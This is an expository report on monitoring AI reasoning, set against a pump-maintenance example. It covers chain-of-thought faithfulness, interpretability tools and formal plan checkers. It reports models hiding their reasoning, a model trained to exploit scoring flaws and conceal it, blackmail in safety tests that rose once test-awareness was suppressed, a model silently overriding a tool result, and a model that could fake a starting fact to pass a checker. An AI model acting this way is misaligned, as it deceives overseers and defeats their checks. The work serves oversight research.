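*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, presents reasoning text as a valuable but fragile opportunity for oversight. The main argument for its value is that models need the text to do hard tasks. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that when a task requires written reasoning, models struggle to hide what they are doing from an observer. METR made a similar case in 2025. Anthropic accepts that its own questions were too easy to test this, and that a model may be unable to leave out its real reasoning on harder tasks.

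But Anthropic also found that faithfulness was, if anything, lower on harder questions. The hints can explain this apparent contradiction, because they make a hard question easy by letting the model copy the answer. An experiment by Du and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave 100 stories of personal conflicts to Qwen3-1.7B and asked whether the narrator was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step, meaning one that substantially affected the verdict, compared with only 15% with a hint.

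Barez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that people should not treat reasoning text as an explanation of how a model reached its answer. Levy and colleagues (2025), whom Du and colleagues cite, regard the text as a store for intermediate results. Someone doing long division similarly writes digits in the margin to keep track of the calculation, not to explain it to a reader. Kambhampati and colleagues go further and object to calling the text "reasoning" at all. In their maze experiments, models trained on solution steps from other mazes performed about as well as models trained on the right steps. This shows that text can be useful without making sense, but because the models were small and built for the experiment, it does not show that the text of today's leading models is meaningless.

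One can accept much of both positions, because reasoning text can be good evidence of how a model worked without fully explaining it. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026), a well-known critic of language models, calls monitoring through reasoning text imperfect and refers to Kambhampati, but he fully supports the call to preserve such monitoring.

The strength of the evidence depends on the type of error. If a wrong plan needs a long calculation, the model probably has to write some of it down, and an observer has a fair chance of seeing it. But leaving out a pressure check takes almost no calculation. A single line in a log could lead the model to omit the check within one pass through the network, so a fitter gets little protection from the argument that models must write out some of their reasoning on hard tasks. That argument will also cover fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing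 anything.

### Training for informative reasoning

Anthropic first tried to raise faithfulness by training Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems and rewarding only correct results. It hoped that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also mention more of what influenced it. Faithfulness scores at first rose by 63% in relative terms on one set of questions and 41% on another. They then levelled off at 28% and 20%, and much more training did not raise them further.

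Pres and colleagues propose the more direct method of rewarding a model when its description of itself matches its behaviour on related inputs. The maintenance assistant would lose reward if it gave the flammable liquid as the reason for its list and then wrote the same list for cold water. It could avoid the loss by giving a truer reason or by changing the list to fit the false one. Changing the list would be dangerous in a plant. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with the user.

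Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained for informativeness itself. They express it as conditional mutual information, where X is the prompt, Z the reasoning text, Y the output, and H the uncertainty measured in bits:

I(Z; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z)

Reading the reasoning can reduce an observer's uncertainty about the output, and this reduction can be measured in bits. If 40 of 100 lists lack the pressure check, an observer who has seen only the requests has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether a given list contains it. Reading the reasoning removes all 0.97 bits if it always reveals whether the check is there, and none if it reads the same either way.

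One of their two methods rewards the model when a monitor, reading its reasoning, judges its behaviour correctly. The other raises the mutual information and doesn't need correct judgements to learn from. Both made monitors more accurate in the test environments, so training can restore at least some of the information. Their analysis also shows that monitoring requires some mutual information, but that the monitor must also be able to use it. Mutual information doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. For example, the sentence "this list will have no pressure check" would remove all uncertainty about the omission without giving any reason for it.

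The first method rewards text that leads to correct judgements, unlike Google's accidental penalty, which favoured text with nothing suspicious in it. To use this method, a developer needs cases where the correct judgement is already known. Testers could create such cases for the pump assistant by planting false log entries, but the model would then learn mainly to report the kinds of influence the testers had thought to plant.

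## Can interpretability tools show the hidden steps?

A model's written reasoning can leave out whatever led it to skip the pressure check, so researchers also try to read the network's activations directly, in a field called interpretability. Their tools can detect some intermediate steps that the model never writes down. Researchers can then test whether such a step matters by altering it and seeing whether the answer changes.

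An inspector at the plant would need more than a few successes before relying on such a tool. Suppose it shows nothing about pressure while the assistant writes its list. That is good evidence that the pressure did not affect the list only if the tool covers everything in the computation that could affect it and rarely misses what is there. To measure the tool's miss rate, testers have to try it on cases where they already know what influenced the output. By the 3/n rule, it would have to find the hidden influence in 300 out of 300 independent cases to bring the 95% upper limit on its miss rate down to 1%.

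### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal patterns that contributed to one answer. To draw one, researchers first train a second network to re-express the model's overlapping activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 5. For a given prompt, a program calculates how strongly each active feature drives later features and the output. The researchers then remove the weak links, group similar features, and identify the main paths.

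In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The word "Texas" doesn't appear in the question or the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the middle step affected the result. The graph also contains a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin.

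The same model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, while the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't what the graph shows. Hint tests can also reveal that an explanation leaves something out, but the graph gave the researchers a partial picture of the computation to compare with the explanation.

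The graphs gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. The second network also reproduces the original imperfectly, so each graph includes error terms for the part that network fails to reproduce. From these, an inspector can see that something is missing, but not what it is. The method also doesn't explain the model's attention. If the assistant dropped the pressure check because of a line in the maintenance log, a graph might show that line's influence without explaining why the model gave it so much weight.

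The California swap is a good test of a step in the graph, but there is no similar test for missing steps, so nobody knows how often a graph omits something important.

### Natural language autoencoders

Reading a graph takes expertise and time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead trained language models to translate activations into ordinary sentences. Their tool has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation for one token and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimises the loss

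L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't reward a text for being true, or even readable. In early experiments, some training runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on text summaries written by another Claude model. This step alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the finished texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information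 seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

In one example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's text already mentioned a rabbit several times at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Anthropic had earlier found the same kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

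To test whether the plan affected the poem, the researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two results, Δ. They then pushed the model's activation at the line break in that direction:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the push. When the push was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The text had captured part of the plan, but not enough to replace it cleanly.

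In a second case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this, as a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". The model was right in this case, but an assistant that treated a plant's pressure gauge the same way could report the zero it expected when the gauge showed something else.

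The verbaliser also produces false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Readers can check claims about the passage against its text, but they have no equivalent source for checking claims about the model's internal reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the verbaliser's output for themes.

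The researchers also tested the verbaliser in cases where they knew at least part of the truth. In one test, they used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score models, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents equipped with the verbaliser found the root cause of this behaviour without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. However, this worked with a verbaliser trained on a layer just before the middle of the network. One trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through never mentioned the scoring systems, although it often mentioned individual habits that the training had produced.

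The tool also missed information in a safety test that tempts a model to blackmail an engineer. In some runs, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test. When applied to 50 random tokens from each response, the tool detected such suspicion less often than a reader of the text did. The verbaliser's texts did not mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to the written remark. The tool could therefore also miss a thought about a valve that the model never writes down.

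FVE measures how much of the variation in the activations the tool reproduces. A small part of that variation may decide the answer, so an FVE of 0.8 doesn't mean that the tool captures 80% of what matters. The verbaliser also writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so the researchers consider the tool impractical to apply to every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

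A cheaper tool lists the words that a model is poised to say, whether or not it goes on to say them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of rates of change. They nudge the activations at a given layer slightly and calculate how the last layer's activations change, both at that token and at later ones. They average the results over 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix for each layer:

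J = average of ∂h_last / ∂h_layer

Averaging removes effects specific to one text and keeps the model's general tendency to turn a given pattern into a given word. To read a new activation h, a program computes W × J × h, where W is the model's own matrix for scoring tokens, and lists the few words with the highest scores. The logit lens leaves out J, so it works less well in earlier layers, where the network represents things differently.

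For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes "spider". When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps changed the answer to the matching one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The lens also showed a longer sequence while Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, with 21 at the top, then 42 some layers later, then 49.

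These word patterns make up a small part of the activations but have a large effect on multi-step reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers located each middle fact without using the lens, then split its pattern into a part made of lens words and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the lens part fixed. A high FVE is therefore weak reassurance, because a tool could reproduce most of an activation and still lose the part that matters most to the reasoning.

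Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest word patterns at every token across a band of layers. They kept the patterns for words the model was about to write, to avoid just blocking its answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but it barely fell on multiple-choice knowledge questions or on judging whether a review was positive. On school mathematics problems, the model did much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written working contained the intermediate results.

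An outside researcher whom Anthropic had asked for a public review found the swaps convincing. Swaps of the middle fact took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of its depth. This gap counts against a simpler explanation he considered, in which the pattern for "France" already contains some of "Paris", so that swapping countries changes the capital without a second step. His team also reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, using only 25 texts to build the lens.

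The reviewer was less sure about experiments in which the model writes at length. In a version of the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested in 71% of runs. Removing patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the model cut that to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Removing the patterns may have changed what the model believed, or it may only have kept the model from writing words that would have steered the rest of its reasoning. He thought the lens was more useful for coming up with explanations than for confirming them, and he wanted more data on false positives.

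For an inspector, the larger problem is that the basic lens misses information. It finds only concepts with one-token names, and it lists words without showing how they relate. From a readout of "suction", "discharge", "open" and "closed", an inspector could not tell which valve is open.

The lens also doesn't show some computations at all. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text and break its lines at about the right width, which requires it to keep track of how many characters it has written, yet no numbers appear in the lens while it does this. Numbers do appear when someone asks for the count, and swapping those in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changes the reply. The same swap has no effect on where the model breaks its lines. Gurnee and colleagues expect that the lens might also fail to show a well-practised misbehaviour. It might likewise fail to show an omission that the maintenance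 assistant had learned from thousands of manuals, since leaving out a step by habit takes no deliberation.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from activations

If a lens can reveal steps that the text omits, a program might use it to flag reasoning that does not match the computation. Wang, He and colleagues built such a detector, VERITAS, in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026). They took pairs of reasoning texts about the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and divided each text into five equal parts. For every layer and part, they calculated the average difference in activations between the faithful and unfaithful texts and used the Jacobian lens to find the words closest to that difference. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were associated with faithful reasoning. They then used a simple classifier to assess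 new reasoning based on how strongly these words registered, where they registered, and how this changed through the text.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful texts. Guessing scores 0.5. Over five datasets, VERITAS averaged 0.749 with the small model Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama 3.1 8B, also a small model. The best rival methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644, respectively. Results ranged from above 0.85 on answers that followed a misleading hint to below 0.65 on biomedical questions.

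Suppose a plant ran a detector of this quality on 1,000 lists, 100 of which came with unfaithful reasoning, and it correctly classified three-quarters of each kind. It would catch 75 of the unfaithful cases and miss 25. It would also flag 225 of the 900 faithful ones, so three out of four alarms would be false. The detector performs even worse on unfamiliar material. When it was trained on one type of question and applied unchanged to another, it kept 88–90% of its balanced accuracy, which fell to about 0.64.

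A more basic difficulty is that other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote most of the reasoning in these datasets, and the two small models only read it. The small models' activations show how they process the text, not how the model that wrote it arrived at it. VERITAS may therefore be detecting signs of unfaithfulness in the text, which can be useful but doesn't show the hidden computation behind it. A fairer test would use the activations of the model that wrote the reasoning, recorded while it was writing.

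An outside tester tested a lens for another small open model, which had learned to follow hints without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 at spotting the hidden behaviour, while a program that only weighed the words in the transcript scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance for concluding that the lens was better.

### Finding causes and ruling them out

These tools are better at suggesting what a network did than at showing what it did not do. Even an unreliable suggestion can be useful, because researchers can check it by other means. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's texts showed that the model had settled on the user's supposed native language long before it answered, often without any sensible clue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty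 training data, and they found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language. The verbaliser sometimes makes things up, but the researchers could confirm this fault from the data itself.

Engineers could investigate the missing pressure check in the same way. If a readout pointed to the maintenance log, they could delete the suspect line and rerun the request. If they found nothing, they would learn little, because the cause might lie in another layer, lack a one-word name or belong to a process too automatic for the lens to show.

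The leading laboratories have moved towards this kind of use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work, but now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to catch misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and to trace the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A certificate of absence would require full understanding, so the change makes such a certificate look more distant.

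Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations. For some purposes, a simple monitor such as a probe may be enough. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to recognise one particular thing, and it takes little compute to run. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that reward hacking leaves a clear internal signal, which probes can detect in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but the approach suits a plant whose operators know which failure they most want to prevent.

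The best reason for optimism is that a monitor for one known failure does not have to cover everything. Testers could measure its miss rate with a few hundred planted log entries, as in a hint test, but the result would apply only to that kind of influence. The monitor could also be one of several layers of checks. It is less likely to share failures with a program that reads only the finished list than with another tool that reads the same activations.

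Testers would have to repeat the measurement after each model update. A plant that rents a closed model over the internet cannot see its activations, so only the developer could make the measurement. However, the plant can always read the list of steps, and a short program can check their order without access to the network's internals.

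## Can a plan be proved safe before it is carried out?

A plant can check the assistant's list without knowing how the model produced it. The language model only proposes plans. A much simpler program, the checker, accepts or rejects each plan by testing it against a specification, a precise statement of what a plan must and must not do. If the specification is right and the checker works, the checker will reject any dangerous plan.

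### Proofs in mathematics

The idea works best in mathematics. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, and that the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof. Mathematicians can accept such a proof without understanding the computation that produced it. Someone still has to read the statement that Lean checked, because the kernel can't check whether it means what people think it means. But the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, and its terms have exact definitions.

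Before anyone can prove that a plan to open a pump is safe, an engineer has to describe the pump's valves, the possible actions and the effect of each action in a formal language. The proof is about that description, so it holds for the real pump only as far as the description is accurate.

### Replaying the list

A plan validator is the simplest kind of checker. VAL, the standard validator for plans in the planning language PDDL, starts from a description of the initial state and goes through the plan one action at a time. It checks each action's preconditions before the action and updates the state afterwards.

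Under the pump rules from the planning example, the correct list passes because every action's preconditions are met when it is reached. The assistant's faulty list puts unbolting straight after draining, so the validator rejects it and reports the step and the unmet precondition, "pressure confirmed as zero". This takes very little computing because the validator follows one list, whereas a planner may have to search through millions.

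### Rules about order

Engineers may also want to state a requirement directly, without spreading it over the preconditions of many actions. Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets them write rules about how facts change over a sequence of states. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

- G p means that p is true in every state.
- F p means that p is true in at least one state, now or later.
- p U q means that q becomes true at some point, and p is true in every state before that.

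With ¬ for "not", the rule that the casing stays shut until someone has confirmed zero pressure is

¬open U zero

The two lists produce these states:

| After step | Correct list | Faulty list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (start) | shut, not confirmed | shut, not confirmed |
| 1 (stop the pump) | shut, not confirmed | shut, not confirmed |
| 2 (close both valves) | shut, not confirmed | shut, not confirmed |
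| 3 (drain the casing) | shut, not confirmed | shut, not confirmed |
| 4 | shut, **confirmed** | **open**, not confirmed |
| 5 | open, confirmed | (no fifth step) |

In the correct list, "zero" becomes true after step 4, and the casing was shut in every earlier state, so the list satisfies the formula. In the faulty list, the casing is open after step 4 and nobody has confirmed zero pressure, so the list violates it.

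A fixed list produces only one sequence of states, but real jobs branch. A valve may stick, the gauge may show pressure, or two fitters may work in either order. Model checking covers such cases by searching all the sequences that a model of the job allows. The model consists of a set of states, the possible starting states, the permitted transitions between states, and labels for what is true in each state. In one common method, a program asks a solver whether any sequence of k steps meets three conditions at once:

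(it begins in a starting state) ∧ (every step is a permitted transition) ∧ (it breaks the rule)

A solver is a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Here, the formula describes a sequence of steps, of a set length, that violates a safety requirement. If the solver finds such values, they form a counterexample, such as a sequence in which a second fitter reopens the suction valve while the first is draining the casing. If it finds none, no violation of that length exists in the model, and the solver can check longer sequences.

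The number of possible states doubles with each yes-or-no fact added, so 60 facts allow more than a billion billion combinations. Solvers don't have to visit each one, but size still limits them. Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and none of the studies in their review showed model checking on plans with hundreds of actions. Isolating a pump is within that range, but shutting down a whole unit might not be.

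Checking is easier when developers set the workflow in advance. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, which checks the graph of steps that an agent may follow and takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. It found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows, and 55% failed a policy on human approval. However, this kind of check cannot cover a plan that the agent creates while it is running.

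### Propose, test, try again

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed putting checkers, which they call critics, in a loop with the language model. For the pump, the loop would work like this:

1. The language model reads the job description and writes a list.
2. A language model converts the list into the format that each critic needs.
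3. Hard critics, such as VAL, test whether the list is correct. Soft critics, which can be language models, judge things like style.
4. If a hard critic objects, a controller turns the objection into a new prompt, such as "unbolting requires confirmed zero pressure", and the language model tries again.
5. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the list or the attempts run out.

The system outputs a plan only after the hard critics have passed it, so every plan it outputs is valid under the specification. The language model affects only how often the system produces one. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, the success rate rose to 82% on block-stacking tasks and 70% on delivery tasks. When the researchers disguised the names in the block-stacking tasks, the rate reached only about 10%.

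The critic has to be a separate program. When GPT-4 judged its own solutions to graph-colouring problems, it did worse than with no critic, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that language models cannot plan by themselves. That claim is harder to defend now that Gemini 3.1 Pro has solved more competition tasks than leading planners. But Gemini's users would still need a validator, because it left 115 of those 360 tasks unsolved and they would not otherwise know which ones.

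Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that if an ordinary planner can solve the task, it may take far less computation than the loop. The loop is more useful where people can check a plan but have no program that can find one. In NASA mission planning, for example, several people and programs each check a different aspect of a plan, and each can at most report "no objection".

Repeated attempts make gaps in the specification more dangerous. Suppose that 1% of the assistant's bad lists pass because the rules overlook something. If the assistant writes 15 bad lists for one job, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. A plant should therefore record how many attempts each accepted list took.

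### Checking during the reasoning

A reasoning model may find a valid plan and then talk itself out of it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, built a system that checks plans while the model is still writing its chain of thought. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", the system pauses it and, in a separate branch, has it write out the action sequence that its reasoning implies so far. VAL tests that sequence, and the result determines what happens next:

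- If the plan is valid, the system stops the model and returns the plan.
- If the plan is safe but incomplete, the model continues.
- If an action breaks a rule, the system adds the error to the model's context.
- If the same error appears at three checkpoints in a row, the system tells the model to rethink the whole plan.

Xu and colleagues tested this with three small open models on 500 planning tasks. They compared it with the usual loop, in which the validator checks only finished plans and the model gets up to three rounds.

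| Method | 7 billion weights | 14 billion | 32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt, no feedback | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Feedback on finished plans | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| Checks during reasoning | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| Both | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |
| Classical planner | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the largest model worked on elevator tasks without feedback, 84.4% of its failures came after it had reached a valid plan. The models also rarely noticed their own errors, revising an unsafe draft plan before the next checkpoint less than 37% of the time on average.

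Extracting a plan from unfinished reasoning is unreliable. In a sample of 128 checkpoints, the extracted plan matched what human readers found in the text 87.5% of the time. An extraction error may waste time or cause a wrong correction, but it cannot make an invalid plan pass, because the system returns the exact sequence that VAL accepted.

The classical planner solved every task, so these tasks don't justify using a language model. Xu and colleagues instead cite VirtualHome, a simulated household with a validator but no ready-made planner. There, the combined method raised the 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 34% to 61%.

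### When the language model writes the formal version

In these experiments, the checker already had a finished formal description. A plant usually has only manuals, drawings and a request in ordinary words, so developers are tempted to let a language model write the formal description too.

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each test case described a situation, a goal and a plan in ordinary language. The language model turned the facts into yes-or-no variables, set their starting values, and wrote each action as a transition with its preconditions. It used an extra variable to keep the actions in order and expressed the goal as an LTL formula, F(goal). NuSMV, a model checker, then tested whether the plan worked. For comparison, the researchers also asked the language models directly whether each plan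 was valid.

| Method | No verdict | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with model checker | 34.6% | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5 with model checker | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o directly | 0% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5 directly | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Precision and recall are calculated with "valid" as the positive verdict. The scores exclude plans that received no verdict, in most cases because the model checker could not read the language model's output. If those plans count as failures, GPT-5 with the model checker reached the right verdict on about 89% of the plans.

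In this test, GPT-5 was more accurate without the model checker, although an engineer can read the formal version and find the wrong transition. About one in 180 of the plans that passed was invalid. Ramani and colleagues also found cases where GPT-5's formal model passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. NuSMV worked correctly, but it was checking GPT-5's version of the plan rather than the original.

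*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to written reasoning. One language model first extracts the facts and constraints from the task without seeing the reasoning, so that it can't drop a constraint to make the reasoning look right. Another translates the reasoning into small steps, each listing the earlier steps it relies on. An ordinary program checks that these references make sense, redoes the calculations and tests the constraints that have an exact form, while a language model judges the rest.

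For the pump, the program could test the constraint "if the casing is open, the pressure is confirmed as zero" after every step. But if the reasoning contained "draining removes the pressure, so no check is needed", a language model would have to decide whether the conclusion follows.

With Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, VeryTrace raised success on robot navigation tasks from 60% to 89% and the score on 30 competition mathematics problems from 25 to 27. On the largest navigation tasks, the program handled 71% of the calculation checks and 36% of the constraint checks by itself. On questions about family relationships, it handled less than 3% of either. In a separate test on school mathematics, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions, so it is a useful filter but doesn't prove anything about a plan. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) also translates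 each reasoning step into formal logic. Any such method tests what the model wrote, which may differ from how it reached its answer.

### A wrong specification

The formula ¬open U zero gave the right verdict on both pump lists, but it has a gap. Suppose a list has the fitter drain the casing, confirm zero pressure, reopen the suction valve and then unbolt the casing. The casing was shut until someone confirmed zero pressure, so the list satisfies the formula, yet the pump is under pressure when the fitter opens it. The validator accepts the list too, unless someone has written into the rules that reopening a valve cancels the earlier reading. A better formula is

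G(open → (zero ∧ closed))

which means that whenever the casing is open, the zero reading exists and both valves are closed. This rejects the new list as well as the original faulty one. An engineer who tested only the first two lists would have had no reason to write it.

Language models make cruder mistakes. Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, use a model to translate household instructions for robots into LTL. Their own example turns "Heat water, add tea, serve" into

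F(heat water) ∧ F(add tea) ∧ F(serve)

This formula requires all three actions but doesn't specify their order, so a robot could serve the tea before heating the water. The same pattern for the pump would allow unbolting first. The formula still passes a syntax check. In VerifyLLM, another language model judges the plan using the formula as a guide, and it may detect the wrong order from common sense. A model checker would accept the plan because it tests only whether the plan satisfies the formula.

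Dantas and colleagues consider translation the field's main bottleneck. Their review cites the Planetarium benchmark, on which GPT-4o wrote planning problems in PDDL from descriptions in ordinary language. Of its translations, 96.1% had valid syntax but only 24.8% had the right meaning, according to a program that compared them with reference versions. Roughly three out of four of the translations with valid syntax therefore described a different problem from the one in the text, and a planner or validator would have accepted them. The best model with extra training for the task got the meaning right in 34.2% of its translations.

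These figures are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4o is old, and Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest rating for certainty. Their review adapted GRADE, a system that medical researchers use to rate evidence. Each claim started at "High" and could lose a level for each of four weaknesses: limited studies, conflicting results, unrealistic test conditions, and too little data. Of the field's nine main claims, two ended at "Moderate" and seven at "Very Low", a rating which means that the true figure is probably substantially different. One of the two "Moderate" claims is that more than 90% of translations into temporal logic have valid syntax, so the field has better evidence about the form of translations than about their meaning.

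The review itself has weaknesses. Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 for work published since 2022, and only one reviewer chose the 38 studies from 71 records. When they repeated the search in September, three of them screened the 37 records it returned and agreed on 32. But all three would have included ten earlier studies that the first search had missed.

Balyo and colleagues report much lower error rates, 4% to 8%, for translating video game goals, but a goal is only one part of a planning problem. Even 4% would be far too high if a plant used the result to decide whether a fitter may unbolt a casing.

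### Catching a wrong translation

One remedy is to run a planner on the translated problem and send any errors back to the language model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, tested this on 1,000 tasks from 13 domains. They first trained each model on correct translations, then allowed up to five rounds of feedback. They measured how often the translated problem led to the same outcome as the reference version, with a similar plan.

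| Model | Untrained | After training | With feedback too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9% | 80.1% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.6% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 33.9% | 56.0% | 58.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.3% | 30.5% | 38.4% |

For the first three models, nearly all the gain came from training. Training made GPT-OSS-20B worse, and feedback only made up for that. The task descriptions also came from fixed templates, which are easier to translate than a plant's own documents.

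A planner's feedback can miss translation errors that matter for safety. The planner reports an error when a problem has no solution, for example because the translation left out a road that a truck needs. Leaving out a safety requirement makes the problem easier to solve, so the planner reports no error. Repairing a reported error could even make the plan less safe. If the planner can't find a way to confirm zero pressure, the language model could clear the error by listing "pressure confirmed as zero" among the starting facts.

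Other checks apply to the formula itself. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) tests whether a translated formula is satisfiable and non-trivial, because a formula that no plan could satisfy, or that every plan satisfies, is certainly wrong. *VerifyLLM*'s tea formula would pass both tests. Several systems that *FOL-Proof* (2026) lists translate the formula back into ordinary language and compare it with the original sentence. *FOL-Proof* itself uses a conventional program to work out the possible readings of a sentence and a solver to compare them with the translation, so the verdict does not come from a language model.

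Redundant translation is another approach. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, an Amazon-led project, have language models translate a statement several times and use a solver to check whether the versions agree. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026)

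 applies the same idea to the requirements for medical devices. Its authors found that repeated translation exposes hidden ambiguity. Take the sentence "depressurise the casing before opening it". One translation might require a zero reading and another only a drained casing. A solver can find a situation where the two disagree, such as a drained casing with pressure still in it, and an engineer can then say which version the plant means.

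If all the translations contain the same misunderstanding, comparing them reveals nothing. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, therefore arrange the candidate translations by strictness instead of counting votes. For the rule "nobody may open a pump that could be under pressure", the candidates might be:

- A: both valves are closed, the gauge reads zero and a supervisor is present.
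- B: both valves are closed and the gauge reads zero.
- C: the gauge reads zero.

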